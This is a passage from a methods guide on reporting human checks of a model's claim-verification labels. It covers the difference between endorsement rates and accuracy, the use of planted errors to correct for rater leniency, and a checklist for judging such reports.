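> One of the model's developers checked ten claims, chosen at random from those the model had labelled "Supported". She could see each claim, its quotation and its label. She approved all ten labels (endorsement rate 100%, 95% Wilson interval 72% to 100%). We did not measure how often she approves wrong labels, so this result does not estimate the model's accuracy. We did not check any claims that the model rejected.

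The original sentence treats approvals as accuracy and extends the result to all the model's labels, including rejections that nobody checked. "Expert" is also misleading if readers will assume the expert was independent.

If the company had included the control items from the earlier example, it could say more:

> Raters who could see the model's labels approved 157 of 200 (an endorsement rate of 78.5%). They also approved 20 of 50 planted errors and 95 of 100 labels we had confirmed as correct. If they miss natural errors as often as planted ones, about 70% of the model's labels are correct (95% interval 55% to 83%).

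### A checklist for readers

1. Could the raters see the verdict they were checking? If they could, or the report doesn't say, treat the result as an endorsement rate.
2. If the report calls the raters "blinded", what information did they lack?
3. Who were the raters, and did any of them build the system or write its rules?
4. Did the sample include cases that the system rejected or did not flag?
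5. How often did the raters approve verdicts known to be wrong? If the report doesn't say, try several values of f and see whether the conclusion survives.
6. Were the planted errors as hard to spot as the system's natural ones?
7. Does the interval for accuracy include the uncertainty in s and f, or only in the endorsement rate?
8. If raters changed their answers after seeing the verdict, what were their first answers?
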